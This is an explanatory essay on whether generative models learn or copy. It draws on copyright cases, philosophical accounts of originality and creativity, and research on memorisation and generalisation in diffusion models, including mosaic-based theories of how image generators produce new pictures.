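# Can a Learning System Learn Without Copying? Learning, Originality and Creativity in Machine Learning

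## What it means to learn, to copy and to be original

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, pictures, music or other material after training on a large number of existing examples, called the training data. People made most of those examples, and many never gave permission for this use. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025), following Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning*, defines a generative model as one that synthesises new examples with "similar statistics to the training data". Much of the dispute over generative models is about whether it matters more that the examples are new or that they are similar to the training data.

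The debate raises three questions. The first is whether statistical learning from examples differs in kind from copying them. The second is whether any person or program can learn without prior material. If none can, it would be odd to criticize a model for needing it. The third is what philosophers' accounts of originality in human art imply about the creativity of generative models.

Most of the slogans come from the view that models only recombine what they took. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists "stochastic parrots" and "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web" among them, and notes that several began as much narrower arguments. The reasoning is roughly that a model's only contact with the world is its training data, so its output must consist of pieces of that data, however small, and those pieces belong to other people. The Copyright Alliance (2026)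 makes a related legal argument in the combined suits against OpenAI. It argues that training on protected works serves no transformative purpose (roughly, no purpose different enough from that of the works themselves), and that AI companies could buy licences in a working market.

The opposite view is that models learn much as people do. In *We Are All Creators*, Linares-Pellicer, Izquierdo-Domenech and colleagues (2025) argue that a generative model "does not steal or copy" but extracts patterns, that training changes the numbers inside it somewhat as experience changes the connections between neurons, and that human artists do not create out of nothing either. They concede that the models have no body, experience or intentions and mostly learn from a fixed collection of files, so even this defence claims only a resemblance to human learning. In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright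 Infringement Litigation*, Kang (2026), writing for a group of authors, makes a similar argument in law. Because authors build on existing works, Kang argues, fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed uses, must keep protecting learning and creative reuse.

Some of this disagreement is about facts that differ from model to model, such as how much of its training data a model retains. Some of it is about what "copy" means. People who call a model's output a copy usually mean that it would not exist without the works the model was trained on, while people who deny it usually mean that the output matches none of those works.

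### Copying

Something copies a source when it resembles the source and the source explains the resemblance.

Resemblance alone does not make a work a copy, a point judges recognised long before generative models existed. The American judge Learned Hand (1924), in a case about the song "Dardanella", held that plagiarism requires more than "mere similarity or even identity", because the law does not forbid people to arrive independently at the same result. The court in *Sheldon et al. v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation et al* (1936) reasoned that a man who had never known Keats's *Ode on a Grecian Urn*, but by some magic composed it anew, would be an author, not a plagiarist. Since nobody can directly observe whether one work was derived from another, courts infer it. Under *Arnstein v Porter*, they look for similarities and evidence that the defendant had access to the work; without evidence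 of access, the similarities must be so striking that they rule out independent creation. For a generative model, the training data show whether it had access to the work, provided that the developer discloses the data.

Causation alone does not make something a copy either. A novel may annoy a reader into writing a book that is unlike it in every respect. The second book would not exist without the first, but it is not a copy. Even causation and resemblance together are not enough unless the causal link explains the resemblance. For example, a photograph in a guidebook may lead a second photographer to the same bridge. The first picture helped cause the second, and the two look alike, but mostly because they show the same bridge.

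*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes a legal test based on the causal half of copying, under which an output infringes a work if it could not have been generated without that work in the training data. This differs from a test of resemblance. An output may depend on a work without copying it, and an output that closely resembles a work may be permissible because the model could have generated it without that work. Applying the test means excluding every copy of the work from the training data, and probably its close imitations too. Otherwise, if a thousand websites carry the same poem, a model that recites it would pass, because removing any one copy changes nothing.

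An output may share wording with a particular work, only a style with an author's books, or only an idea. Liang and Lu print a passage by ChatGPT in which a woman and a boy cross a bridge and keep walking. The passage appears nowhere in Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, but a reader of that novel immediately recognizes his style. By the causal definition, this is copying a style. It generally does not infringe American copyright law, which protects expression but not ideas, methods or styles.

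How far copyright extends beyond exact wording depends on the work. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) describes protection as thin for a news report, where only near-verbatim copying counts, and thick for a novel, where even a thorough rewording may infringe if it keeps the distinctive characters and the structure of the story. Critics of current law argue that most of the value in many arts lies in style, so a model can displace an artist without infringing copyright. Defenders reply that a right over a style would give one person control of a whole area of creative work. When an illustrator says a model copied her and its developer says it copied none of her pictures, both may be right, because the model may have copied only her style.

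### A table and a line

Two programs are given the number pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and each must return the second number of a pair when it receives the first. One is a lookup table that stores the pairs. It returns 4 for 2 but has no answer for 10. The other fits a straight line to the pairs and finds that "twice the input" passes through all of them. For 10 it returns 20, a number that does not appear in the data.

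A system learns from examples when they change it so that it does better on cases that were not among them. Doing well on such cases is called generalisation. A lookup table stores its examples but does not learn from them, because it cannot generalise to new cases.

The data alone did not determine the line. The curve y = 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) also passes through all three pairs, because the added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3, but it gives 524 for 10. Multiplying the added term by a suitable constant can produce any answer for 10 while still fitting the three pairs exactly. The program gave 20 because it considered only straight lines. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some conclusions over others that fit the same data equally well. Every learner needs one, and there is a mathematical proof that no learner is free of assumptions.

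The example also contradicts the claim that a statistical learner can only recombine, under Liang and Lu's two exact models of recombination. A blend is a weighted average of existing works, and a splice takes each of its features from one existing work or another. Every blend of the three pairs lies on the line segment between (1, 2) and (3, 6). The splices are pairs such as (1, 6) or (3, 2), and blends of splices never leave the rectangle that the splices span. The pair (10, 20) is far outside that rectangle. A straight line reaches it by extending a regularity past the data, at the risk that the regularity stops holding there. Experiments would have to show whether large models do anything comparable with prose and pictures.

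### Training, memorisation and the copy in the model

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine its output, and training adjusts them to reduce error. The line program needs only one weight, w, and its answer is w times the input. If w starts at 0, all three answers are 0 and the squared errors add up to 4 + 16 + 36 = 56. The program works out how the error would change if w rose a little, then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the error. With a step of 0.025 times the slope of the error, w goes from 0 to 1.4, then to 1.82, then to 1.946, while the error falls from 56 to about 5, 0.5 and 0.04. The weight settles at 2. Large models have billions of weights and a much more complicated path from input to output, but the procedure is the same in principle.

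A language model works with text that a program has cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Its error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, so a probability of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39 and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. To produce text, the system draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats. A setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent. Developers usually also train the model further on sample answers and on people's preferences, which changes the same weights. Lin blames the temperature setting and this further training for most of the blandness that critics attribute to averaging.

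*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) describes how a diffusion model learns to make pictures. Training adds random noise to a picture in many small steps until only noise is visible, and the network learns to undo those steps. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it little by little.

In both cases, the finished model stores numerical parameters and not the works it was trained on. Linares-Pellicer and colleagues rest much of their argument on this. The number example supports it but also shows its limit. After training, the three pairs can be deleted, and no one can tell from the remaining number 2 which pairs they were, since (5, 10) would have led to it as well. But suppose the pairs had been (1, 7), (2, 1) and (3, 6), which follow no simple rule, and the program had fitted a parabola with three weights. The parabola passes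 exactly through all three points, so anyone who enters 1, 2 and 3 gets back 7, 1 and 6. This program has kept all its training data, even though it too stores only weights.

Memorisation is a model's retention of a particular training example, and extraction is the exact or near-exact recovery of such an example from the model's output. Two signs of memorisation are that a model can reproduce the example and that it depends on it, and one can be present without the other. The fitted line gives 4 for 2, which reproduces a training pair, but it would do so even if (2, 4) had never been in the data, since the other two pairs fix the same line. Haviv and colleagues point out that some apparent memorisation in language models is likewise only generalisation or a very common phrase. They also cite theoretical work according to which learning requires some retention of the data even in simple problems,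 though the theorems do not establish whether copyright protects what is retained. Pham counts a generated picture as memorised if it lies within a set distance of its nearest neighbour in the training set, and finds that the share of such pictures falls as the training set grows, but that networks with more weights need a larger training set before it falls.

Copies can therefore occur in the training data, the output or the model itself, and an argument about one does not carry over to the others. Developers copy files to assemble training data, but an American court still held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) that training on books was fair use. One can check the output for copying by comparing it with the source. The model is harder to judge. The legal scholars Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model has memorised a work when one can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial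 portion of that work, and that this may make the model a copy in law. A German court adopted this view in *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

Haviv and colleagues disagree because opening a PDF takes only standard software, while extracting a work from a model takes effort, luck and prior knowledge. The claimants in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, for example, got Getty's trademark out of an image generator by imitating the exact structure of Getty's real captions. Haviv and colleagues add that researchers can reconstruct from brain scans what picture a person is looking at, yet nobody infers that the brain contains a copy. Their objection is good when the prompt supplies much of the output, but much weaker when a few words produce pages of text, since those pages can hardly have come from the prompt.

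### Creativity and originality

Psychologists mostly agree on what they call the standard definition of creativity, under which a creative idea or product is both new and valuable. Novelty is difference from what existed before, and one can measure it on the product alone. It is easy to achieve, since even a random string of letters is new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) cites Kant's remark that there can be "original nonsense". According to Langkau in *Theories of Creativity*, philosophers generally add that the thing must come about in a certain way, which may exclude current AI. One possible requirement is that an agent must have made it intentionally.

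An idea can be new to the person who has it even if someone else had it first. Margaret Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden calls the girl's idea psychologically creative, though "personal creativity" fits as well. An idea is historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Boden adds that we might withhold credit from the girl if an adult had been feeding her the key ideas in conversation. A language model that produced the same comparison would almost certainly have had *Macbeth* in its training data, so the presumption would be against giving it credit.

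Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, such as a horse and wings to make Pegasus. Exploratory creativity searches within a set of rules. English grammar, for example, allows any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used this freedom to call Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as Schoenberg did when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in its home key. On this scheme, models that only recombine could still have combinational creativity, but not the other two kinds. Boden does require the combined ideas to have an intelligible link that is worth making, so a random combination, like that produced by shaking marbles in a bag, is not enough.

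Originality differs from novelty. It requires that what is new in a work came from its maker and not from a source, so the work alone does not show whether it is original. A copy of an existing novel with all the names changed is a new text, but it is not original. Newton's calculus was original even if Leibniz had developed calculus first, because Newton did not get it from Leibniz. Kronfeldner (2017), in *Explaining creativity*, defines originality as partial independence from the causal influence of an original.

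Kronfeldner contrasts originality with learning as well as with copying. A potter who makes another pot of the kind usual in her culture need not have copied any particular pot, but she learned to make pots that way, and for Kronfeldner this is enough to deny that she is creative. If Kronfeldner is right, a proof that generative models learn without copying would answer the charge of plagiarism but would not show that the models are original. On her account, however, originality requires only partial independence from what one has learned. The chemist Kekulé reported that he found the ring structure of benzene in a dream of a snake seizing its own tail. He could not have used the dream without the chemistry he had learned from others, but that chemistry did not include the ring, and Kronfeldner counts him as original.

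## Two image generators trained on different faces

One can test whether a generated picture depends on particular photographs by training a second model without them and checking whether it makes the same picture. In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) ran this test with faces from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. They shrank the photographs to 80 by 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates, and drew two sets with no photograph in common. They then trained a separate diffusion model on each set, and repeated this with set sizes from a single photograph to 100,000. The two models in each pair had the same design and started from the same noise, so the relevant difference between them was the photographs they were trained on.

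When trained on 1, 10 or 100 photographs, each model produced a near copy of one of them. With 1,000, the output still resembled a training photograph but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two models produced almost the same face, which no longer resembled the photographs in either set.

The researchers found the same convergence with photographs of bedrooms and with a second network design. With only 100 bedroom photographs for training, the outputs were combinations of patches from those photographs, a clear case of recombination. Even with 100,000 faces, the agreement was not perfect. From some starting noise, the two models agreed for roughly half of the denoising and then produced different faces.

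### The counterfactual argument

If an output would have been the same without a given work, it was not copied from that work. The second model was trained on none of the first model's 100,000 photographs and made almost the same face, so the first model did not copy the face from any one of them. Liang and Lu's legal test applies this kind of reasoning to one work at a time, as does Vitaly Feldman's measure of memorisation, which compares models trained with and without a single example. This experiment is a much stricter test because it replaces the whole training set.

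The argument also assumes that no duplicate could take the missing work's place, as one could for the poem on a thousand websites. Removing near-duplicates mostly ensures this for photographs, but not for people, because CelebA contains many celebrities more than once and the filter removed only pictures that were almost the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the models did not copy photographs, but weaker evidence that they never reproduced someone's likeness.

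The argument needs a second model because a face that resembles no single training photograph could still be a patchwork of several, as with the bedrooms. A face patched together from the first set's photographs would be very hard to reproduce with patches from the second set's, unless the patches were so small or so ordinary that any large collection of faces contained them.

### What the faces have in common

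One objection is that each model may simply have copied what faces have in common, because two large sets of faces contain different photographs but much the same range of faces.

The objection is largely right about the facts. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained networks of two designs on separate sets of 30,000 faces and again got similar pictures from the same noise. They then reduced each set to its average picture and its covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of pixels brightens and darkens together. A linear formula using only these two summaries turned the same noise into nearly identical pictures for both sets, and these somewhat resembled the networks' pictures. When the researchers divided the photographs so that the summaries differed between the sets, the networks produced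 much less similar pictures.

The word "copied" is harder to defend, because it would apply to everyone who learns a regularity from examples. The faces share a distribution, which specifies how probable each possible picture is. The distribution a model learns resembles that of the photographs, and the photographs explain the resemblance, so by the definition of copying given earlier, one may say that the model copied it. By the same definition, a pollster who estimates a national vote from a sample of a thousand people has copied the electorate, and the program that found "twice the input" has copied the rule behind its three pairs. The word would then no longer distinguish copying from learning, a distinction that critics of generative models need.

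An experiment by Kadkhodaie and colleagues gives another reason to distinguish the two. They rearranged the pixels of 100,000 faces in the same random order. This loses no information, because anyone who knows the order can undo it, and the faces have as much in common as before. Yet a network trained on the rearranged faces was much worse at removing noise. A photocopier would reproduce scrambled and ordinary faces equally well, but the network did better on ordinary faces because its inductive bias suits pictures in which neighbouring pixels are related.

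Still, this defence depends partly on the choice of faces, because photographers don't create the features that faces share, such as the position of the eyes above the nose. Suppose instead that both sets consist of drawings by one illustrator. The two models might agree just as closely without either having copied any particular drawing. But the drawings share her style, which she did create, and a third model trained only on other people's drawings would probably not produce it. So "copying" still has a meaning when applied to a distribution, provided that the common features come from an identifiable maker and would disappear from the output if that maker's works were removed from the training data. Whether a model passes the counterfactual test then depends on whether one removes a single drawing or all of her drawings.

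The same distinction matters for the people who photographed the faces. Each photograph was dispensable, but the models would not have produced faces without any photographs of faces. Similarly, no single ballot decides an election won by thousands of votes, but the ballots together do. This could support a claim by the photographers as a group, for instance to payment, but it does not show that either model plagiarised any one of them.

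### Agreement does not prove that the models learned the right thing

Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-perfect agreement between models trained on different data. They recognise that models could agree and still be wrong, and offer the quality of the pictures as partial evidence that the models are right. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, worked out how large the gap between agreement and correctness can be. They use three measures, each scaled so that 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap.

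Their measure of memorisation, *m*, is the overlap between a generated picture and the training picture most like it. Their measure of convergence, *q*, is the overlap between the pictures that two separately trained models make from the same noise *z*:

*q* = average over *z* of |*x*₀(*z*) · *x*₁(*z*)| / (‖*x*₀(*z*)‖ ‖*x*₁(*z*)‖)

Here *x*₀(*z*) and *x*₁(*z*) are the two pictures, written as lists of pixel values. The numerator is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products, and the denominator removes the effect of overall brightness. The third measure, *Q*, is the overlap between the two models' estimates of the main factor in the data, which is the direction in which the examples vary most. In photographs, this might be the lighting or the pose.

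Maillard and Goldt calculate all three for a simple linear model whose data vary equally in every direction except one, where they vary more by an amount β. Memorisation fades after relatively few examples. Convergence rises smoothly once the number of examples is comparable to the number of dimensions, which for pictures is the number of pixel values. But *Q* stays at zero until the number of examples per dimension passes 1/β², then rises abruptly. If β is 0.5, the threshold is four examples per dimension. Just below it, their formula for *q* (without the optional smoothing term) gives about 0.93. The two models would then make almost the same pictures without having learned anything about the main factor.

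Real photographs complicate this, because a few broad patterns of light and dark account for most of their variation and any two models learn those quickly. *Q* is therefore high almost from the start. Maillard and Goldt correct for this by breaking each picture into waves of different fineness and weighting them equally before looking for the main factor. The corrected measure rises sharply as the training set grows, both in diffusion models they trained and in the pictures that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. So the models trained on faces do seem to have found the main factor. Their agreement alone could not have shown this, because two models could also agree if both left out the same part of the data, for example if neither ever produced a beard.

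None of this weakens the argument about copying. If two models with no photograph in common make the same mistake, neither copied it from a photograph. But Maillard and Goldt's result does weaken the stronger claim that models which agree have learned what faces are like. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) similarly separates novelty, meaning that the outputs are not copies, from fidelity to the true distribution. For example, a model that outputs pure noise is perfectly novel but has no fidelity.

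### Longer training brings the copies back

The number of photographs affects whether a model copies, and so does when the developer stops the training. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) stress in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* that a sufficiently powerful diffusion model that minimised its training error perfectly would output only its training pictures.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, repeated the two-model test with 2,048 faces in each set and compared the outputs throughout training. At first the two models made nearly identical pictures. Later the pictures diverged, as each model's outputs became more like its own training set. The researchers also trained models with about half a billion weights on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 small pictures of animals and vehicles. By the end of training, the share of outputs that were copies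 ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for smaller ones. But when they stopped training on the largest set just before copying began, the model produced good pictures and no copies. They found that a diffusion model trained on Wikipedia text also generalised first and memorised later.

The delay before a model starts copying grows in proportion to its training set. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with small greyscale faces in which one network made good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces it had. Copies appeared after roughly 300 steps per face, which is 300,000 steps for a thousand faces and three million for ten thousand. Larger sets delayed copying even when models processed their entire set at every step, so seeing each face less often cannot be the only cause of the delay. A set above a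 certain size, which depends on the network, cannot be memorised however long the training lasts.

Marion and Wu think such results largely settle why large diffusion models do not memorise, since with a very large training set copying would start only after more training than anyone would pay for. Their own experiments confirm that larger training sets delay memorisation, and show that larger models memorise sooner. But these experiments used tiny pictures, and Marion and Wu acknowledge that some of their findings may not carry over to larger models and datasets. Individual pictures can also be copied even when copying in general starts late. Researchers have extracted near-exact training images from Imagen, a Google image generator whose developers had reported no overfitting.

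That example comes from *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026). Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues doubt that generalisation and memorisation are such separate phases. They trained 15 models on separate sets of 1,024 faces and compared the outputs in pairs. The outputs were most alike early in training, then began to diverge while the models were still getting better at removing noise from unseen faces, which is the usual sign that training should continue. At the usual stopping point, some generated faces had features very close to those of the nearest training photograph, but fewer than one in a thousand met the standard criterion for a copy.

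This makes the counterfactual argument harder to apply to models with small training sets. A face generated by such a model would have looked different if the model had trained on other photographs, so the argument cannot show that the model did not copy. That difference does not prove copying either, because the face may depend on many photographs without closely resembling any of them. For these models there is a range between learning and copying, and a criterion that counts only near-exact copies will miss most of it.

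### Which pictures a model memorises first

*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) tests three views about which pictures a model memorises first. The first is that it memorises unusual pictures first, because general rules describe them badly and the remaining error is concentrated on them. The second is that pictures made up of common features come first, because the model gets more practice at those features. The third is that rarity makes no difference.

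It is hard to measure how typical a picture is, so the researchers began with strings of 16 symbols. An artificial grammar builds each string by replacing one symbol with a pair, then each symbol in that pair with another pair, and so on for four rounds. Every symbol has four permitted pairs. In one round, the researchers made some replacements more frequent than others, so that they could calculate exactly how probable each string was. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 different strings, which ruled out repetition as an explanation. At intervals, they had each model generate 100,000 strings and noted when each training string first appeared. The grammar permits more than six billion strings, so a training string was unlikely to appear by coincidence.

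The more probable strings appeared earlier, but the researchers found no such preference when the uneven frequencies were in the first round of replacement.

The models reproduced parts of training strings before whole ones. A model that had learned only the grammar would sometimes produce half of a training string by chance, so the researchers measured the excess over chance. If chance alone would make 20% of the generated halves match the training data and 60% do match, the excess is 40 points out of a possible 80, which gives a score of 0.5. This score rose fastest for halves built with the most frequent replacements. It rose before the models produced any detectable number of complete copies, so checking only for complete copies would have missed the early partial copying.

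Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used CelebA again for real pictures. Each photograph in it has labels for 40 attributes, such as baldness or lipstick, and they estimated how typical each face was from the frequencies and combinations of these attributes. They trained a model on 10,000 faces, generated 50,000 pictures at each checkpoint and recorded when the model first produced a near copy of each training face. It copied typical faces earlier. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from the strings, because 40 labels describe a face only crudely. Before the copying began, the model also went through a phase in which common features appeared more often in its new faces than in faces in general. The researchers identify this with the blandness that people call "slop", and they found that the phase lasted longer in a smaller model.

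If this holds for larger image generators, conventional pictures are at risk of being copied earlier in training than unusual ones, though longer training puts the unusual ones at risk too. The pattern may not hold for language models. Several earlier studies found that rare or atypical texts were overrepresented among those that language models had memorised, and Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues leave open whether models that predict the next token also memorise typical examples first.

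## How an image generator makes pictures that were not in its training set

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) explains how small image generators make pictures that were not in their training set, which the experiment with two separate sets of faces did not explain. Kamb and Ganguli derived a formula that uses only the training pictures and the starting noise to predict, fairly accurately, which picture a trained network will make. On their account, each new picture is a mosaic of small pieces of training pictures, as people who call these models collage machines have been saying.

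### Why a perfect model could only copy

Write a training picture *y* as a list of pixel values. To prepare an exercise for the network, the training program shrinks these values and adds noise:

*x* = √*a* · *y* + √(1 − *a*) · *n*

Here *x* is the noisy picture, *n* is random noise, and *a* is a number that falls from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure noise. The network estimates *n* from *x*, and training reduces the squared error of its estimates.

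The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the probability-weighted average of all the noise that could have produced *x*. Because *x* must have started as one of a finite number of training pictures, the possible noisy pictures at any given noise level form a mixture of clouds, each centred on one shrunken training picture. Guessing the noise amounts to guessing which cloud *x* came from.

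The best guess determines the score, which is the direction in which *x* must change to become more probable:

*s*(*x*) = 1/(1 − *a*) · Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(*x*) · (√*a* · *y*ᵢ − *x*)

*w*ᵢ(*x*) = exp(−‖*x* − √*a* · *y*ᵢ‖² / 2(1 − *a*)) / Σⱼ exp(−‖*x* − √*a* · *y*ⱼ‖² / 2(1 − *a*))

The sum Σᵢ runs over all training pictures *y*ᵢ. √*a* · *y*ᵢ − *x* is an arrow from the current picture *x* to the centre of *y*ᵢ's cloud. The weight *w*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability that *x* started as *y*ᵢ. It depends on 1 − *a*, the variance of the noise, and on the squared distance ‖*x* − √*a* · *y*ᵢ‖², the sum of the squared differences between pixels. The function exp makes the weight fall off very quickly with distance, and the denominator, in which *j* also runs over all training pictures, makes the weights add up to 1. The score pulls *x* towards all the training pictures at once, with the most likely ones pulling hardest.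 At each step of generation, the program moves *x* a little in the direction of the score, while undoing the shrinking.

Suppose the training set has only two pictures, each a single pixel. One is black, with the value −1, and the other is white, with the value 1. The current noisy pixel is 0.3. When *a* is 0.5, the formula gives white a probability of 70%. When *a* rises to 0.9, the same pixel value gives white a probability of 99.7%, because so little noise could hardly have moved a black pixel to 0.3. The pull also brings the pixel closer to white, which raises the probability of white further. The pixel ends at exactly 1. Real pictures have thousands of pixels and lie much further apart, so one of them usually has nearly all the probability early on.

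A model that learned this score exactly would therefore output only training pictures. Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality must come from the network's failure to achieve its training objective. The physicist Giulio Biroli describes this as a paradox in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity* (2025). But the network fails only as measured by training error, which developers use as a stand-in for how well the model handles pictures it has not seen. A model that could only copy would handle those pictures badly.

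### How two limits produce mosaics

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which process a picture by sliding small filters across it. These networks have two limits. The first is locality, which means that what the network does to a pixel depends only on the pixels in some neighbourhood around it. The second is translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, because the filters are the same everywhere.

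Kamb and Ganguli then worked out the best score a network can have under both limits. The formula has the same form, but each pixel now has its own weights, which depend only on its neighbourhood, and the sum is over patches from any position in any training picture. So the top left of a new picture can move towards one training picture while the bottom right moves towards another.

Equivariance alone would give only shifted copies of the training pictures. Locality alone would let the model combine patches from different pictures, but each patch would have to stay in its original position. With both, the model can combine patches and place them anywhere. Real networks depart slightly from equivariance because they usually surround the picture with zeros, which the network can use to detect how close a pixel is to the border.

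Suppose there are two training pictures, A and B, each a strip of four patches. A perfect model can output only the originals, AAAA and BBBB. If each patch instead comes independently from A or B, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible pictures, and 14 of them are new. With a thousand training pictures, there would be a trillion possible pictures.

In real networks the neighbourhoods overlap, so adjacent patches have to agree. Suppose each strip shows a line running from left to right, and patches agree if the line continues unbroken from one to the next. A new strip can switch between A and B only at a seam where the lines in A and B are at the same height. If the lines meet at all three seams, all 16 pictures remain possible. If they meet only at the middle seam, four remain: AAAA, BBBB, AABB and BBAA. If they never meet, the model can only copy A or B. Each seam where the lines meet doubles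 the number of possible pictures.

In Kamb and Ganguli's example, the two training pictures are all black and all white, and each neighbourhood is three by three pixels. Agreement then means that every pixel has the majority colour of the nine pixels centred on it. A single white pixel on black is impossible, since the other eight are black, but a white stripe two pixels wide across the whole picture is allowed. More generally, they prove that if the process settles down, every pixel of the finished picture has the same value as the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings.

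Kamb and Ganguli measured the neighbourhood in trained networks and found that it was large at the start of generation and shrank to three by three pixels in the last steps. The early steps therefore fix the broad layout, and the later ones fix the details.

### How well the formula predicts real networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained networks of two convolutional designs on four collections of small pictures. They gave the same noise to each network and to the formula, then compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel using *r*², a measure of agreement that is 1 for a perfect match. They fitted the formula to the networks only by adjusting the size of the neighbourhood at each step. The table gives the median *r*² over 100 pictures for the design that the formula predicted best and for a network with attention, which lets every part of a picture depend on every other part.

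| Training pictures | Network | Mosaic formula | Perfect (memorising) model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | convolutional | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothing | convolutional | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Animals and vehicles | convolutional | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces | convolutional | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Animals and vehicles | with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

Simple pictures resemble one another anyway, so even a memorising model reaches 0.68 on clothing (last column) without explaining anything new. The result for animals and vehicles is therefore more impressive than the similar figure for clothing.

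The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on clothing sometimes made trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the formula usually did the same when it started from the same noise. Late in the process, the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide, so whether one part of the picture becomes a leg cannot depend on how many legs are forming elsewhere. A theory adjusted only to produce plausible pictures would probably not have reproduced these errors.

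Networks with attention often made a recognisable object where the formula gave only a patchwork. Kamb and Ganguli's conference slides show a three-eyed dog made by such a network, and the eyes line up with features in the formula's patchwork. In *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to a convolutional network with one attention layer at the end. They concluded that attention arranges the local features consistently across the picture, and confirmed this on a dataset they built for the purpose.

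The match is closer early in training. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, compared a local formula with networks that use attention, including diffusion transformers, which are built mainly from attention. Median agreement reached about 0.85 to 0.93 after 10 to 30 passes through the training data, then slowly declined. These networks apparently begin by making mosaics and later learn something the formula leaves out.

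Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, derived the same kind of formula for pictures whose pixels can take only a few values. With eight values, the formula and the trained network agreed on a pixel's most likely value 92% of the time for three-by-three-pixel neighbourhoods, but only 82% for seven-by-seven ones. There are about 134 million possible three-by-three patches and more than 10⁴⁴ seven-by-seven ones, so the training set contains nothing similar to most of the larger patches. They also tested models that fill in blanked-out pixels. Under the two limits, a perfectly trained model of this kind would look up the training patches that match every visible pixel. With five-by-five neighbourhoods, the trained networks behaved much more like a weighted average that also counts partial matches, even when an exact match was available.

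Unlike the networks in these tests, large commercial generators use attention throughout, follow written prompts, and commonly work on a compressed version of the picture. In *Fast and Scalable Analytical Diffusion*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a similar formula on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs, by using only the training pictures that still mattered at each step. This makes the formula practical on a large collection, but does not show that it can predict what a large commercial system would draw. Language models are a further difficulty for the theory because they produce new text without either of the two limits. Biroli said in Quanta Magazine that the theory is a very important part of the story but "not the whole story".

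### Whether the network or the data makes the pieces small

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the network's design, but *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the training pictures. In most photographs, a pixel's value is strongly related to its neighbours' values and only weakly to those of distant pixels, so any good method of removing noise will rely mainly on the neighbours. The paper shows that the best linear method, which has no convolutional design, is local in much the same way, and that the pattern of dependence is very different on specialised collections of pictures. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar local bias in networks of several designs, which also suggests that convolution is not the only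 cause.

The data cannot be the whole explanation either. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained variants of one convolutional network on the same 1,000 faces. The standard variant, which shrinks the picture in three stages before enlarging it, made new and fairly realistic faces. With four stages, which widen the neighbourhood, the network mostly copied training faces, and with two it made badly distorted ones. A narrower network with the standard neighbourhood made blurred faces. Since the data never changed, the design must matter. Locality is not the only part of the design that matters, because the narrower network had the same neighbourhood as the standard one. The two explanations can also be combined. According to the survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), the most accurate formula so far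 adds neighbourhoods derived from the data to Kamb and Ganguli's two limits.

Hunt and colleagues give a condition for copying that accounts for both, at least for models that follow such formulas. Singling out one of 1,024 training pictures takes ten bits of information, so a model trained on that many memorises when a pixel's noisy neighbourhood carries more than ten bits about which picture it came from, and generalises when it carries fewer. A larger training set, more noise and a smaller neighbourhood all make copying less likely. In their experiments, good generation stayed close to the boundary between memorising and generalising, and the neighbourhood shrank as the noise cleared.

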